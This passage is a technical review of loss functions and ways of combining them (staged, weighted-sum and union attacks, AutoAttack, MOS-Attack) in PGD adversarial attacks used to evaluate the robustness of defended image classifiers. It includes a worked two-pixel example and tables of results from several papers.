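These averages mix ordinary adversarially trained networks with defences that strongly mask their gradients, and the masked ones determine the ranking. With PGD, three networks account for about three quarters of CE's deficit against CW. On one of them, accuracy was 85.7% under attack with CE and 0.5% with CW.

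With the PGD settings in the table, DLR was stronger than CW on only five of the 43 networks. On the other 38, CW left accuracy about one point lower on average. DLR's advantage on the five was large enough to make average accuracy across all the networks almost equal for the two losses. With APGD, DLR was stronger on average overall, but only because of the same five networks. On the rest, CW was stronger by about 0.6 points on average.

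AutoAttack reduced the published robust accuracy of each of those five networks by 23 to 40 points. These networks come from the four training methods that *Imbalanced Gradients* found most misleading for margin attacks: adversarial interpolation, feature scattering, bilateral adversarial training and sensible adversarial training. DLR's apparent weakness may help here. Some of these methods use label smoothing, which flattens the logits of the wrong classes. That brings r close to 1, so the attack raises the runner-up logit and almost ignores the true class. On these networks, raising the highest wrong logit alone had also worked better than following the full margin. Croce and Hein did not test this explanation.

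DLR's success on these networks also depended on large steps. On one of the bilateral networks, DLR left 48.6% accuracy with PGD steps of ε/4 and 36.6% with APGD, which begins with steps of 2ε. The same switch improved CW by only about two points.

DLR's advantage disappears on leading models. Xie and colleagues tested 29 highly ranked networks from RobustBench with 100 steps of PGD, and CW was stronger than DLR on 28. The difference was usually below 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 but between 0.4 and 1.3 on ImageNet, where DLR was weaker even than CE on eight of 11 networks. With a thousand classes, many logits could rank third, which may be part of the reason.

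For attacks with an l2 budget, the choice of loss matters less. On each of the six networks Croce and Hein tested, the APGD results for the three losses were within one point of each other.

### Other ways to set the scale

Yu and Xu's MIFPE loss, like DLR, is unchanged when the logits are shifted or multiplied by a positive constant, but it uses the logits of every class. In Xie and colleagues' PGD tests, MIFPE beat DLR on 28 of the 29 networks, by 0.6 to 2.7 points. Scale invariance itself therefore does not explain DLR's weaker results on these networks.

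#### Scaled logits with noise

Schwinn and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, studied which classes 19 defended networks assigned to attacked inputs. They attribute inaccurate evaluations to overconfidence in some models, underconfidence in others, and untargeted attacks that reach only a few of the wrong classes.

Their loss, called Jitter, deals with confidence by rescaling the logits before the softmax:

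$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, z}{\max_i |z_i|}\right)$$

The attack then adds random noise to these probabilities and maximises their squared distance from the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. With α = 10, no two rescaled logits can differ by more than 20, far below the gap of 87 at which single-precision exponentials begin to underflow. The rescaling also enlarges the small logits of an underconfident network, which could otherwise spread the attack evenly over all classes.

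The noise addresses the third property. For noise n, the gradient of the squared distance gives class i a weight proportional to p̂_i − y_i + n_i, where y_i is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. Fresh noise at each step changes these weights at random, so the attack can move towards wrong classes that a plain margin leaves out. However, if the noise on the true class exceeds 1 − p̂_y, that class's own term points the wrong way for that step.

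Once the image is misclassified, the Jitter loss also rewards smaller changes to it. Schwinn and colleagues report a higher success rate than with earlier losses and considerably smaller changes on average. Unlike DLR, Jitter is affected by adding the same constant to every logit. Adding 100 to each of the logits (3, 1, 0) doesn't change the predicted class, but the rescaled logits become 10, 9.8 and 9.7 instead of 10, 3.3 and 0.

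#### The case against rescaling

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue against rescaling the logits in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 20 steps of PGD per target, using the plain targeted margin z_t − z_y and six rescaled versions of it. The table shows how many of the 10,000 test images the network misclassified under each version.

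| Margin | Misclassified | Found by this version but not the plain margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logits | 5,219 | – |
| Difference of softmax probabilities | 5,172 | 4 |
| Divided by z_y | 5,165 | 5 |
| Divided by z_y + z_t | 5,165 | 5 |
| Divided by largest minus smallest logit | 5,121 | 3 |
| Targeted DLR | 5,078 | 2 |
| Difference of sigmoids | 4,820 | 1 |

The two versions with identical scores are the same attack. If both logits are positive, each loss rises exactly when the ratio z_t/z_y rises, so PGD takes the same steps with either.

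Of the two shift- and scale-invariant versions, the one that divides by the full range of the logits broke 43 more images than targeted DLR. This fits their gradients. Targeted DLR makes the attack raise the true class's logit when the target ranks low, but dividing by the full range never does, since no target can lie below the smallest logit.

Gao and colleagues suggest that evaluators with enough computing power should combine several rescalings, because each finds some images that the plain margin misses. On this network the benefit would be tiny, because targeted DLR added only two images to the plain margin's total. It also missed 143 images that the plain margin found. But the experiment covers only one network with ordinary adversarial training, and Croce and Hein's results also favour CW on such networks. It does not test rescaling on the kind of network with masked gradients where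 DLR did much better.

The minimum-margin attack uses the plain targeted margin with APGD's step-size rule. It tries the wrong classes in order of their probability on the original image and stops as soon as one succeeds. With three targets and 20 steps each, it reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 46.69% in 126 seconds, while AutoAttack with targeted losses reduced it to 46.12% in 5,970 seconds. Three targets worked less well on SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers, where this version reduced accuracy to 49.15% and AutoAttack to 47.36%. With nine targets and 100 steps each, the minimum-margin attack reached 47.29% on SVHN in less than a fifth of AutoAttack's time.

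## Three ways to use the losses together, on a worked example

CE, CW and DLR can fail on different images, so evaluators often use several of them. A weighted-sum attack maximizes a fixed mixture of the losses in a single run. A staged attack switches losses partway through a run and continues from the current point. A worst-case union runs a separate attack with each loss and counts an image as broken if any run succeeds. The three methods give different results on the following example, which is small enough to check by hand.

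### One image, two pixels, three classes

The image has two pixel values, which the attacker changes by d₁ and d₂ under an l2 budget of 1. The allowed region is therefore a disc of radius 1, ignoring the usual limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values. Class 1 is the true class and its logit is always 0, so the logit of each wrong class equals its margin:

$$z_1 = 0, \qquad z_2 = -a + d_1, \qquad z_3 = -b + 3d_2$$

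Class 2 responds only to the first pixel, and class 3 responds only to the second, three times as strongly. Class 2 can reach a margin of at most 1 − a, at the point (1, 0), and class 3 can reach at most 3 − b, at (0, 1).

- **Case A** has a = 1.2 and b = 2. Class 2 starts closer to the true class but cannot get above −0.2. Class 3 can reach 1, and any point with d₂ above 2/3 fools the classifier.
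- **Scaled case A** multiplies every logit by 20. All decisions stay the same, and so do the adversarial examples.
- **Case B** has a = 0.98 and b = 3.1. Class 2 can just overtake the true class, with a margin of 0.02, while class 3 cannot get above −0.1.

Each attack runs plain PGD from the original image for up to 100 steps of length 1, stopping as soon as the classifier is wrong. The table shows where the attack ends up with each loss and whether it succeeds.

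| Loss | Case A | Scaled case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | (0.60, 0.80), succeeds | (1, 0), fails | (0.17, 0.99), fails |
| CW | (1, 0), fails | (1, 0), fails | (1, 0), succeeds |
| DLR | (0.97, −0.25), fails | (0.97, −0.25), fails | (0.99, −0.13), succeeds |

In case A, the CW attack moves toward class 2, the runner-up, and goes straight to (1, 0). Class 2 is still the runner-up there, with a margin of −0.2 compared with −2 for class 3, so the attack stays at that point.

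CE weights the two classes by e^−1.2 = 0.301 and e^−2 = 0.135, but class 3 responds three times as strongly to its pixel, so the gradient points along (0.301, 0.406). A step of length 1 in that direction reaches about (0.60, 0.80), where class 3 has a margin of 0.41.

DLR raises the runner-up logit and lowers the third-ranked one. Its direction at the original image is (1, −1.8), so the first step goes to (0.49, −0.87) and pushes the margin of class 3 from −2 to −4.6. The attack then turns back towards class 2 but settles at (0.97, −0.25), where the margin of class 2 is −0.23, slightly worse than the margin CW reached.

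Scaling the logits by 20 makes the CE attack, the only one that had succeeded, fail too. The CE weights of classes 2 and 3 are now in the ratio of e^−24 to e^−40, so class 2 has almost nine million times the weight of class 3. The CE attack therefore follows the wrong class to (1, 0), as the CW attack does, and all three losses now miss an adversarial example at (0, 1). The CE attack would fail in exact arithmetic too.

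In case B, the first CE step reaches (0.94, 0.34), where the logit for class 2 is only 0.04 below that of the true class. On the edge of the disc, an attack can only raise the margin for one class by lowering the margin for the other, and class 3 has the steeper slope. Later steps therefore move round the edge, away from class 2, and settle at (0.17, 0.99), with margins of −0.81 for class 2 and −0.14 for class 3. This point is correctly classified, but its CE is 0.84, compared with 0.73 at the adversarial example (1, 0), so the attack fails even though it maximises its loss.

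### The weighted sum

A weighted sum gives each loss L_k a fixed weight w_k and climbs the total:

```
x' = x
repeat T times:
    g = gradient of w_1*L_1 + ... + w_K*L_K at x'
    x' = project(x' + step * g / length(g))
    if the classifier is wrong at x': return "broken"
return "not broken"
```

This takes T gradient steps, the same as an attack with one loss. All the losses depend on the same logits, so each step needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025) combine up to eight losses this way in *MOS-Attack* and calculate that the extra arithmetic is small compared with the network's own computation.

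The difficulty is choosing the weights. What matters is how much each loss contributes to the gradient, and that depends on the scale of the logits. These are the gradient lengths at the original image:

| | CE | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.35 | 1 | 1.03 |
| Scaled case A | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 20 | 1.03 |

Multiplying the logits by 20 makes the CW gradient 20 times as long, leaves the DLR gradient unchanged and almost eliminates the CE gradient. In case A, the CE and CW gradients balance when the CE weight is about three times the CW weight. In the scaled version, it must be about 26 billion times the CW weight. The balance also shifts during a run, because the CE gradient grows as the classifier becomes less confident.

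Consider γ · CE + (1 − γ) · CW. While class 2 is the runner-up, this mixture gives class 2 a weight of γp₂ + 1 − γ and class 3 a weight of only γp₃. In case A the outcome depends on γ:

- With γ = 0.25, the attack stops close to (1, 0) and fails.
- With γ = 0.5, it creeps round the edge of the disc until class 3 becomes the runner-up. The CW part then starts to help, and the attack succeeds after about 40 steps.
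- With γ = 0.75, it succeeds on the third step.

All three mixtures succeed on the first step in case B, so the results so far favor γ = 0.75. Doubling the logits in case A makes that mixture fail, although CE alone still succeeds on its second step. With the doubled logits, no value of γ works, because CE and CW both lead to (1, 0). An evaluator who tunes γ on one network therefore has little reason to trust it on another. Antoniou and colleagues found that the strength of such mixtures varied with γ on real networks.

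Dividing each gradient by its own length before adding them would remove the difference in size, but the gradients can still partly cancel. In case A, the first CE step points along (0.60, 0.80) and the first DLR step along (0.49, −0.87). Their sum is (1.08, −0.07), which leads almost straight towards class 2. The combined attack settles near (0.99, 0.13) and fails, even though CE alone succeeds in one step.

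#### Raising the lowest loss instead of the sum

Guo and colleagues treat the choice of weights as a multi-objective optimisation problem. Usually no single point maximises every loss, so the best compromises form a set called the Pareto front, where raising one loss means lowering another. If the front curves inwards, a weighted sum can miss some of these compromises whatever its weights. The Tchebycheff method can reach them all because it raises whichever weighted loss is lowest. However, it still needs weights, and its objective has kinks where a different weighted loss becomes the lowest.

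Their attack gives every loss the same weight and smooths out the kinks. For a single attacked image δ and losses f₁ to f_m, the objective is

$$g(\delta) = -\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-f_i(\delta)/\mu}$$

where μ controls the smoothing. This is approximately the smallest of the m losses, so most of the gradient weight goes to whichever loss is lowest. Equal weights do not make the losses comparable, though. In case A, the losses start at 0.36 for CE, −1.2 for CW and −0.6 for DLR. With μ = 1, CW therefore gets 57% of the weight, DLR 31% and CE, the only loss that works, 12%. Plain PGD on this objective ends near (1, 0) and fails. In the scaled version CW starts at −24 and receives practically all the weight.

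The full method reduces this problem by attacking several copies of the image at once and scoring each loss by the copy that does best on it, so no single copy has to do well on every loss. If there are as many copies as losses, each loss can have its own copy, which comes close to a union of separate runs. Guo and colleagues mostly use five copies for eight losses over 50 iterations. This takes 250 gradient steps, compared with 400 for eight separate runs, and performs about as well.

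### The staged attack

A staged attack follows only one loss at a time. Antoniou and colleagues divide T steps into K equal stages:

$$L^{(t)} = L_k \quad \text{for} \quad \frac{(k-1)\,T}{K} \le t < \frac{k\,T}{K}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

Each stage starts where the last one ended:

```
x' = x
for k = 1 to K:
    repeat T/K times:
        g = gradient of L_k at x'
        x' = project(x' + step * g / length(g))
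        if the classifier is wrong at x': return "broken"
return "not broken"
```

The attack again takes T gradient steps in total. It needs no weights, because it never adds two losses together, and dividing each gradient by its length removes any difference in size between them. Instead, the evaluator has to choose the order of the losses and when to make each switch.

Antoniou and colleagues describe the earlier stages as an elaborate way of choosing a starting point for the last one. This can help or harm the attack. With T = 100 and two stages of 50 steps, the worked example gives these results:

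| Order | Case A | Scaled case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE, then CW | succeeds at step 1 | fails | fails |
| CW, then CE | succeeds at step 53 | fails | succeeds at step 1 |

In case A, the attack still succeeds when it starts with CW. The first stage ends at (1, 0), where class 3, with its steeper slope included, still has a third of the total weight in the CE gradient. The CE stage then moves around the edge of the disc and succeeds on its third step.

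In case B, the CE stage ends near (0.17, 0.99). Class 3 is now the runner-up, so the CW stage targets it and stops at (0, 1) with a margin of −0.1. CW would have found an adversarial example in one step from the original image, but the CE stage has moved the attack to a part of the disc from which CW can no longer reach one.

The timing of the switch also matters, because a longer first stage can make the whole attack weaker. In case B, CE takes about 19 steps to make class 3 the runner-up. If the attack had switched to CW after ten steps, class 2 would still have been ahead of class 3, and CW would have succeeded within two more steps. Using DLR instead of CW gives the same successes and failures in cases A and B, in both orders.

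Antoniou and colleagues found that starting with CE gave a stronger attack than starting with CW on the real networks they tested, so this example does not show that CW should come first in general.

In the scaled version of case A, neither order succeeds. CE and CW both lead to (1, 0), so the attack stays there after the switch. Switching losses can move a stuck attack only if the new loss's gradient points in a different direction.

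Some attacks lie between a weighted sum and a staged attack. GAMA-PGD, which Antoniou and colleagues use for comparison, maximises the CW margin plus the squared distance between the logits of the attacked image and those of the original. The distance term starts with 50 times the weight of the margin, and its weight falls steadily to zero over the first quarter of the run. The early steps therefore mostly change the logits as much as possible in any direction, and the later ones maximise only the margin.

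### The worst-case union

In a union, every loss has its own run from the original image, or from a random point near it:

```
for k = 1 to K:
    x' = x
    repeat T times:
        g = gradient of L_k at x'
        x' = project(x' + step * g / length(g))
        if the classifier is wrong at x': return "broken"
return "not broken"
```

This takes up to K · T gradient steps, because every loss gets a full run. An image that is misclassified early needs fewer steps, since the remaining losses don't have to run on it. An evaluator with only T steps can give each loss T/K of them, as Antoniou and colleagues did to compare the union fairly with the other methods.

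In the example, the union of CE and CW succeeds in case A because of CE and in case B because of CW. It fails in the scaled version because both losses fail there, and adding DLR does not help.

A union breaks at least as many images as any of its members would alone, provided that each member keeps the same number of steps and the same starting point. Weighted sums and staged attacks have no such guarantee, as the mixture of CE and DLR showed in case A and CE followed by CW showed in case B. The guarantee may not hold when the losses split a fixed number of steps, because a loss that needs 80 steps will fail if it gets only 50. On real networks, Antoniou and colleagues found their staged attack slightly stronger than a union with the same total number of steps.

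The order of the runs affects how much compute a union takes but not its result, apart from differences between random starting points. An evaluator can therefore run the attack that needs the least compute first.

The evaluator has to combine the runs image by image. Suppose CE breaks 45 of 100 images and CW breaks 47, including 40 that CE also breaks. Together they break 45 + 47 − 40 = 52, so robust accuracy is 48%. The better run alone would give 53%. Croce and Hein make the same point about their own ensemble, in which two attacks can leave similar accuracies while succeeding on different images. On the network with bilateral adversarial training, the four attacks left accuracies of 69.62%, 29.73%, 29.10% and 66.77% when run separately, and the whole ensemble left 26.9%.

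Randomised classifiers need a different rule because they may get an image wrong once by chance, and this happens more often as an evaluator tries more attacks. Croce and Hein therefore chose, for each image, the attack that fooled the classifier most often in five repeated classifications, and reported the average accuracy against the chosen attacks.

### AutoAttack, the best-known union

AutoAttack is a union of four attacks, but only the first two are PGD attacks with the losses compared here. In *Less is more?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues counted the passes each attack used on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at an l∞ budget of 8/255. They counted forward and backward passes separately, so one APGD step counts as about two passes. The last column gives the running total per image on a wide residual network.

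| Part, in order | What it does | Work on an image that survives | Average passes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with CE | seeks any wrong class | 1 run of 100 steps | 196 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | seeks one chosen class per run | 9 runs of 100 steps | 1,440 |
| Targeted FAB | seeks the smallest successful change | 9 runs of 100 steps | 3,290 |
| Square Attack | tries random changes, without gradients | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries | 6,683 |

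Croce and Hein mention five restarts for each gradient attack in their paper's introduction, but their description of the ensemble has only one run for CE and one for each of nine target classes. The targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so all of them are targeted, while ImageNet has 999.

AutoAttack does not include the CW loss, but its second attack uses a targeted loss whose numerator is a targeted margin, so it still tries one rival class at a time.

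AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one of its four parts breaks it, so it needs far more passes on robust networks than on weak ones. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran it on 30 networks under three norms. The average per image ranged from 183 passes, on a network with zero robust accuracy, to 7,566, on one with 77.1%. Each additional percentage point of robust accuracy added roughly 100 passes to the average, because an image that survives all four parts takes nearly 10,000.

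Square Attack accounts for about half of the computation in the table. On the three ordinary robust networks that Melis and colleagues tested, FAB and Square Attack together raised the attack's success rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points. On a fourth network, which relies on obfuscated gradients, Square Attack alone added about ten points. Dropping Square Attack to save time therefore makes almost no difference on networks with useful gradients, but it leaves the evaluation without its only method that works when gradients aren't useful.

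#### Unions with a fixed budget

AutoAttack has no setting for how much computation to use. Scionis and colleagues instead build unions of attacks limited to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They start with an empty union and repeatedly give more passes to whichever attack improves the results most per added pass. They chose the allocations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others.

Their attacks look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so a single evaluation gives robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. The candidates include versions of APGD with CE and with DLR. For l∞, the selection procedure used both losses at all three compute budgets. With 12,000 passes, it allocated 4,300 to DLR, 3,200 to CE and the remaining 4,500 to two other attacks. It could have dropped either loss, so its use of both suggests that each finds small adversarial changes that the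 other misses. But every candidate relies on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that their combined attacks cannot reliably evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients.

### One run for each wrong class

Scaled case A defeats all three losses and every combination of them tried above, yet its adversarial examples are easy to find. An attack that maximises z₃ − z₁ moves from the original image straight to (0, 1), where class 3 has a margin of 20. Trying each wrong class as a target succeeds in all three cases:

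| Attack | Case A | Scaled case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of CE and CW, γ = 0.25 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Weighted sum of CE and CW, γ = 0.75 | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| CE, then CW | succeeds | fails | fails |
| CW, then CE | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| Union of CE, CW and DLR | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| One run for each wrong class | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

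This is also a worst-case union, but its members differ in target class rather than loss formula. It is sure to succeed here because the logits are linear. It can fail on real networks, so Gowal and colleagues also give a version that adds one run with the ordinary CW margin. For ten classes, each round has nine targeted runs and one CW run, each starting from a new random point, and takes ten times as many gradient steps as a single attack.

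Random restarts can also make the attack succeed in the scaled case. A CW run succeeds there only if class 3 is already the runner-up at the starting point, which is true of 34% of the disc. An evaluator would need eight random starts for a 96% chance of success, whereas two targeted runs are certain to succeed.

The shortcut of targeting only the highest-scoring wrong classes would fail in case A if the evaluator tried just one, because class 2 scores higher than class 3 but only class 3 can overtake the true class.

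## What combining the losses gains in experiments

On adversarially trained networks, switching losses partway through an attack usually lowers measured robust accuracy by about one percentage point more than the best single loss does in the same number of steps. The broadest evidence comes from Antoniou and colleagues, who attacked 25 networks from RobustBench (15 for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet). Each attack took 100 steps of size ε/4 under the usual l∞ budgets. It started from the original image and had no restarts, so random starting points could not affect the comparison.

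The table shows the robust accuracy of six of these networks. The last four columns give the losses in the order the attack used them, with the steps divided equally.

| Network | CE | CW | DLR | CE, CW | CE, DLR | CW, DLR | CE, CW, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 52.24% | 52.59% | 53.55% | 50.29% | 50.22% | 52.63% | 50.27% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.47% | 54.21% | 54.39% | 53.45% | 53.43% | 54.23% | 53.41% |
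| CIFAR-10, geometry-aware training | 66.67% | 60.40% | 60.59% | 59.78% | 59.69% | 60.37% | 59.69% |
| CIFAR-100, pre-training | 33.17% | 30.84% | 32.34% | 29.43% | 29.43% | 30.83% | 29.36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 29.50% | 27.32% | 27.60% | 25.64% | 25.62% | 27.32% | 25.66% |
| ImageNet, standard adversarial training | 32.64% | 32.64% | 33.16% | 30.00% | 29.94% | 32.66% | 29.96% |

The three-stage attack beat the best single loss on all 25 networks, by 0.43 to 2.68 points. The average gain was 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet.

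Nearly all of the gain comes from pairing CE with one of the other two losses. CW followed by DLR never differed from CW alone by more than 0.06 points. Adding a CW stage between CE and DLR helped on nine networks, hurt on ten and made no difference on six. The largest change was 0.07 points.

CE can be a good first stage even where it is a poor attack by itself. On the network trained with geometry-aware training, which gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, CE alone left accuracy six points higher than CW did. Yet 50 steps of CE followed by 50 of CW lowered accuracy more than 100 steps of CW.

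Alone, DLR was weaker than CW on all 25 networks, but after a CE stage it was slightly stronger than CW on 22 and equal on the other three. This is probably because DLR's gradient pushes hardest against the third-ranked class when the image is far from the decision boundary, and a CE stage would move the image closer to the boundary before the DLR stage begins.

### Stages, unions and weighted sums compared

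Antoniou and colleagues also compared different ways of combining CE and CW on the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, always with 100 steps in total. These are the average robust accuracies:

| Use of the two losses | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| CE alone | 58.47% |
| Weighted sum, column labelled γ = 0.25 | 57.09% |
| CW alone | 56.95% |
| Weighted sum, column labelled γ = 0.75 | 56.87% |
| CW for 50 steps, then CE for 50 | 56.20% |
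| Union of 50 steps of CE and 50 of CW | 56.08% |
| CE for 50 steps, then CW for 50 | 55.80% |

The labels of the two weighted sums look swapped. According to the caption, γ is the weight on CE, so the attack with γ = 0.75 should behave more like CE. But on the geometry-aware network, where CE left 66.67% accuracy and CW left 60.40%, the result listed for γ = 0.75 is 60.86%, which is closer to CW, and the result for γ = 0.25 is 63.88%, which is closer to CE. The two networks on which CE was stronger than CW show the same reversal. A swap would not affect the ranking of the methods, because the union beat both weighted sums on all 15 networks.

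Compared with the better single loss on each network, the union of CE and CW lowered accuracy by 0.77 points on average, and the staged attack, CE followed by CW, lowered it by 1.05. Running both losses separately from the original image therefore achieves about three quarters of the staged attack's gain. The rest comes from letting CW continue from the point CE reached.

Continuing from an earlier stage helps only when CE runs before CW. On all 15 networks, CW followed by CE beat the best single loss but was weaker than the union of separate CW and CE runs. After 50 steps of CW, starting CE from the original image worked better than continuing from where CW had stopped.

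### Comparisons with other attacks

On the same 15 networks, the three-stage attack reduced accuracy more than APGD with CE, APGD with DLR, or FAB, each run once for 100 iterations. It beat the strongest of the three by 0.11 to 1.08 points, with an average of 0.42. It did so with a fixed step size and no momentum. But AutoAttack uses the stronger targeted versions of DLR and FAB, so the comparison does not show that one staged run can replace AutoAttack.

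GAMA-PGD was a closer competitor. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, maximise

$$L(x') = \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda\, \|p(x') - p(x)\|_2^2$$

where p(x) is the vector of probabilities for the original image and the weight λ falls steadily to zero during the first part of the run. Antoniou and colleagues describe the last term as a distance between logits, but the original paper computes both the margin and the distance from probabilities.

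The distance term has no gradient at the original image, where the distance is zero, so the attack starts from noise that moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget. The term then gives most weight to the classes whose probabilities have changed most, so the attack tends to keep going in the same direction. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this effect to momentum. They also argue that the term smooths the loss surface early in the run and then fades out, so that the attack's final steps optimize only the true margin.

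In the GAMA paper's tests on ten CIFAR-10 networks, one run of GAMA-PGD lowered accuracy more than five runs of APGD with DLR on every network. On a TRADES network, for example, accuracy fell to 53.29% under GAMA-PGD and 54.04% under APGD. Removing parts of GAMA-PGD and testing it on the same network showed that the fading distance term and the noisy start both helped. A margin between probabilities also worked better than a margin between logits.

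Antoniou and colleagues used GAMA-PGD's step sizes, which begin at 2ε and drop tenfold twice, in their three-stage attack. With one run each, the staged attack was stronger than GAMA-PGD on 11 of 15 networks, equal on two and weaker on two. Its average lead was only 0.13 points, and more than half of that came from the geometry-aware network, where it led by 1.10. It was also stronger on 13 networks than the margin decomposition attack, which starts with one term of the margin and then uses both, with an average lead of 0.12 points. The pattern was similar with five random restarts.

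These leads are about as large as the effect of the step sizes alone. Replacing the fixed steps of ε/4 with GAMA-PGD's step-size schedule lowered the staged attack's average by 0.13 points. Comparing two multi-loss attacks with different step sizes may therefore measure the effect of the steps rather than the losses.

### Is it the switch that helps?

Antoniou and colleagues suggest that GAMA-PGD and margin decomposition work because they change the loss during the attack, rather than for the reasons their inventors gave. While GAMA-PGD's distance term is fading, the attack in effect uses a new loss at every step. For margin decomposition, they argue that CE, CW and DLR each contain several logits and should therefore have imbalanced gradients, so if a staged attack with these losses still performs better, balancing the gradients may not be what matters. They present both explanations as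 possibilities and call for more experiments on GAMA-PGD.

Measurements on three networks tracked how far the image moved at each step. With a single loss, the movements shrank as the attack settled, while with several losses they jumped at each switch. This shows that switching losses moves the attack away from where it had settled, but not that moving it in just any way would help.

Experiments reported in support of switching losses show that not every switch helps. Switching from CW to DLR gained nothing, and switching from CW to CE was worse than restarting the attack. Switching helps most when CE comes first and a margin loss comes later. The gain therefore more likely comes from searching broadly at first, as CE does, and narrowing the search as the attack approaches the decision boundary.

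A single loss can work about as well as switching between losses. Yu and Xu's MIFPE, for example, rescales the logits before applying CE. Xie and colleagues compared it with the alternating attack of Antoniou and colleagues on 29 leading networks, using ordinary PGD. Accuracy under the two attacks differed by no more than 0.2 points on 28 of them. The exception was an ImageNet model that combines two classifiers, which had 62.53% accuracy under MIFPE and 59.29% under the alternating attack.

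The case against margin decomposition is weaker still, because the 15 networks did not include any of the four on which raising only the highest wrong logit, without switching losses, had beaten the full margin. *Imbalanced Gradients* also tracked the imbalance during attacks on one of these four networks, using five images. Only the attack that raised the wrong logit brought the margin's two terms steadily towards balance. For another image, lowering the true class's logit left the margin flat, while moving in the opposite direction increased it sharply. *Imbalanced Gradients* concludes that the attack could succeed there by raising the true logit, which a change of loss alone would not explain.

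Several experiments could separate the explanations:

- **A switch without a new loss.** Run CW in two stages and restart the step size at the halfway point. Margin decomposition restarts its step size in this way, as does the three-stage attack when it copies that schedule. If CW followed by CW gains as much as CE followed by CW, the larger steps are responsible. This cannot explain the main results of Antoniou and colleagues, which used a fixed step size.
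- **A random first stage.** Replace the CE stage with the same number of steps towards a random combination of logits. If that works equally well, the attack only needs to be moved somewhere else. If CE works better, its direction matters.
- **One abrupt change in GAMA-PGD.** Keep the distance term at full strength for a quarter of the run and then remove it. An equally strong attack would favour switching over gradual smoothing.
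- **CE before CW on the four imbalanced networks.** On these, CE had about the same success as lowering the true logit alone. If imbalance is the obstacle, a CE stage should help less than a stage that raises the highest wrong logit.

### How little cross-entropy is enough

Al-Najjar and Jelasity used far less CE than Antoniou and colleagues and still obtained a clear gain. Their hybrid attack, Variant A, uses CE in APGD's initialisation and DLR in its main loop. The initialisation computes the gradient once, averaging it over several passes through the network in case the network is random. For an ordinary network every pass gives the same result, so each run uses a single CE gradient.

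The CE gradient has a large effect because APGD's long first step moves almost every pixel value to one edge of its allowed range, and the gradient determines which edge. The remaining steps start from there and use DLR.

The table gives robust accuracy on three of the 12 networks tested. Another version, Variant A+, adds a few steps between the CE gradient and the DLR attack.

| Network | CE | DLR | Variant A | Variant A+ | Targeted APGD |
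|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28-10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

On the CIFAR-10 network, the single CE gradient closed 60% of the gap between untargeted DLR and targeted APGD. The hybrid attacks took about 275 seconds, the same as DLR alone, while the targeted attack took 1,938 seconds. Across all 12 networks, Variant A lowered accuracy by 0.18 to 1.10 points more than DLR did. Variant A+ came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on every network except the SVHN one.

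The extra steps in Variant A+ maximise the negative of the targeted DLR loss, which pushes the image away from the class with the tenth-highest logit, the least likely class on CIFAR-10. The derivatives suggest why this helps. Suppose the logits are 10, 6, 5, 4 and 0, with the first class true and the last as the target. Maximising the negated loss lowers the true and target logits and raises the third- and fourth-highest ones. This makes more wrong classes competitive with the true class before the DLR attack focuses on fewer of them, much as a CE step would.

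Swapping the two losses, so that one DLR gradient was followed by CE, gave a weaker attack than DLR alone. Antoniou and colleagues had found that CW or DLR followed by CE beat any loss used alone, but their first stage lasted 50 steps and could fool the model on many images by itself. With only one DLR gradient, the attack is essentially a CE attack.

These results make it less likely that the benefit comes from helping a stalled attack make progress again, because no attack has had time to stall after one step. The choice of starting direction is a better explanation, at least for DLR.

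### Maximising all the losses at once

MOS-Attack keeps all of its losses active throughout the run. Guo and colleagues attack K copies of an image together and maximise

$$g(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_K) = -\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left( \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_i(\delta_k)/\mu} \right)^{-1}$$

where f_i(δ_k) is the value of loss i on copy k. The inner sum approximately selects the best copy for each loss, the outer part selects the lowest of the resulting losses, and μ again controls the smoothing.

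Suppose there are two losses and two copies, and μ is 1. If each copy scores 1 on both losses, the objective is 1.00. If one copy scores 2 on the first loss and 0 on the second, and the other copy scores the reverse, the objective is 1.43. The objective is therefore higher when the copies specialise, even though the average loss is the same in both cases.

This did not work with CE, CW and DLR. The next table gives success rates (100% minus robust accuracy) for three CIFAR-10 networks with the same large architecture. Guo and colleagues measured the first three columns with 50 iterations and one copy. The last column comes from Xie and colleagues' tests of the alternating attack, which took 100 steps.

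| Accuracy on unaltered images | APGD with CE | CE, CW and DLR at once | Three searched losses at once | Alternating losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.7% | 31.43% | 31.19% | 33.51% | 33.65% |
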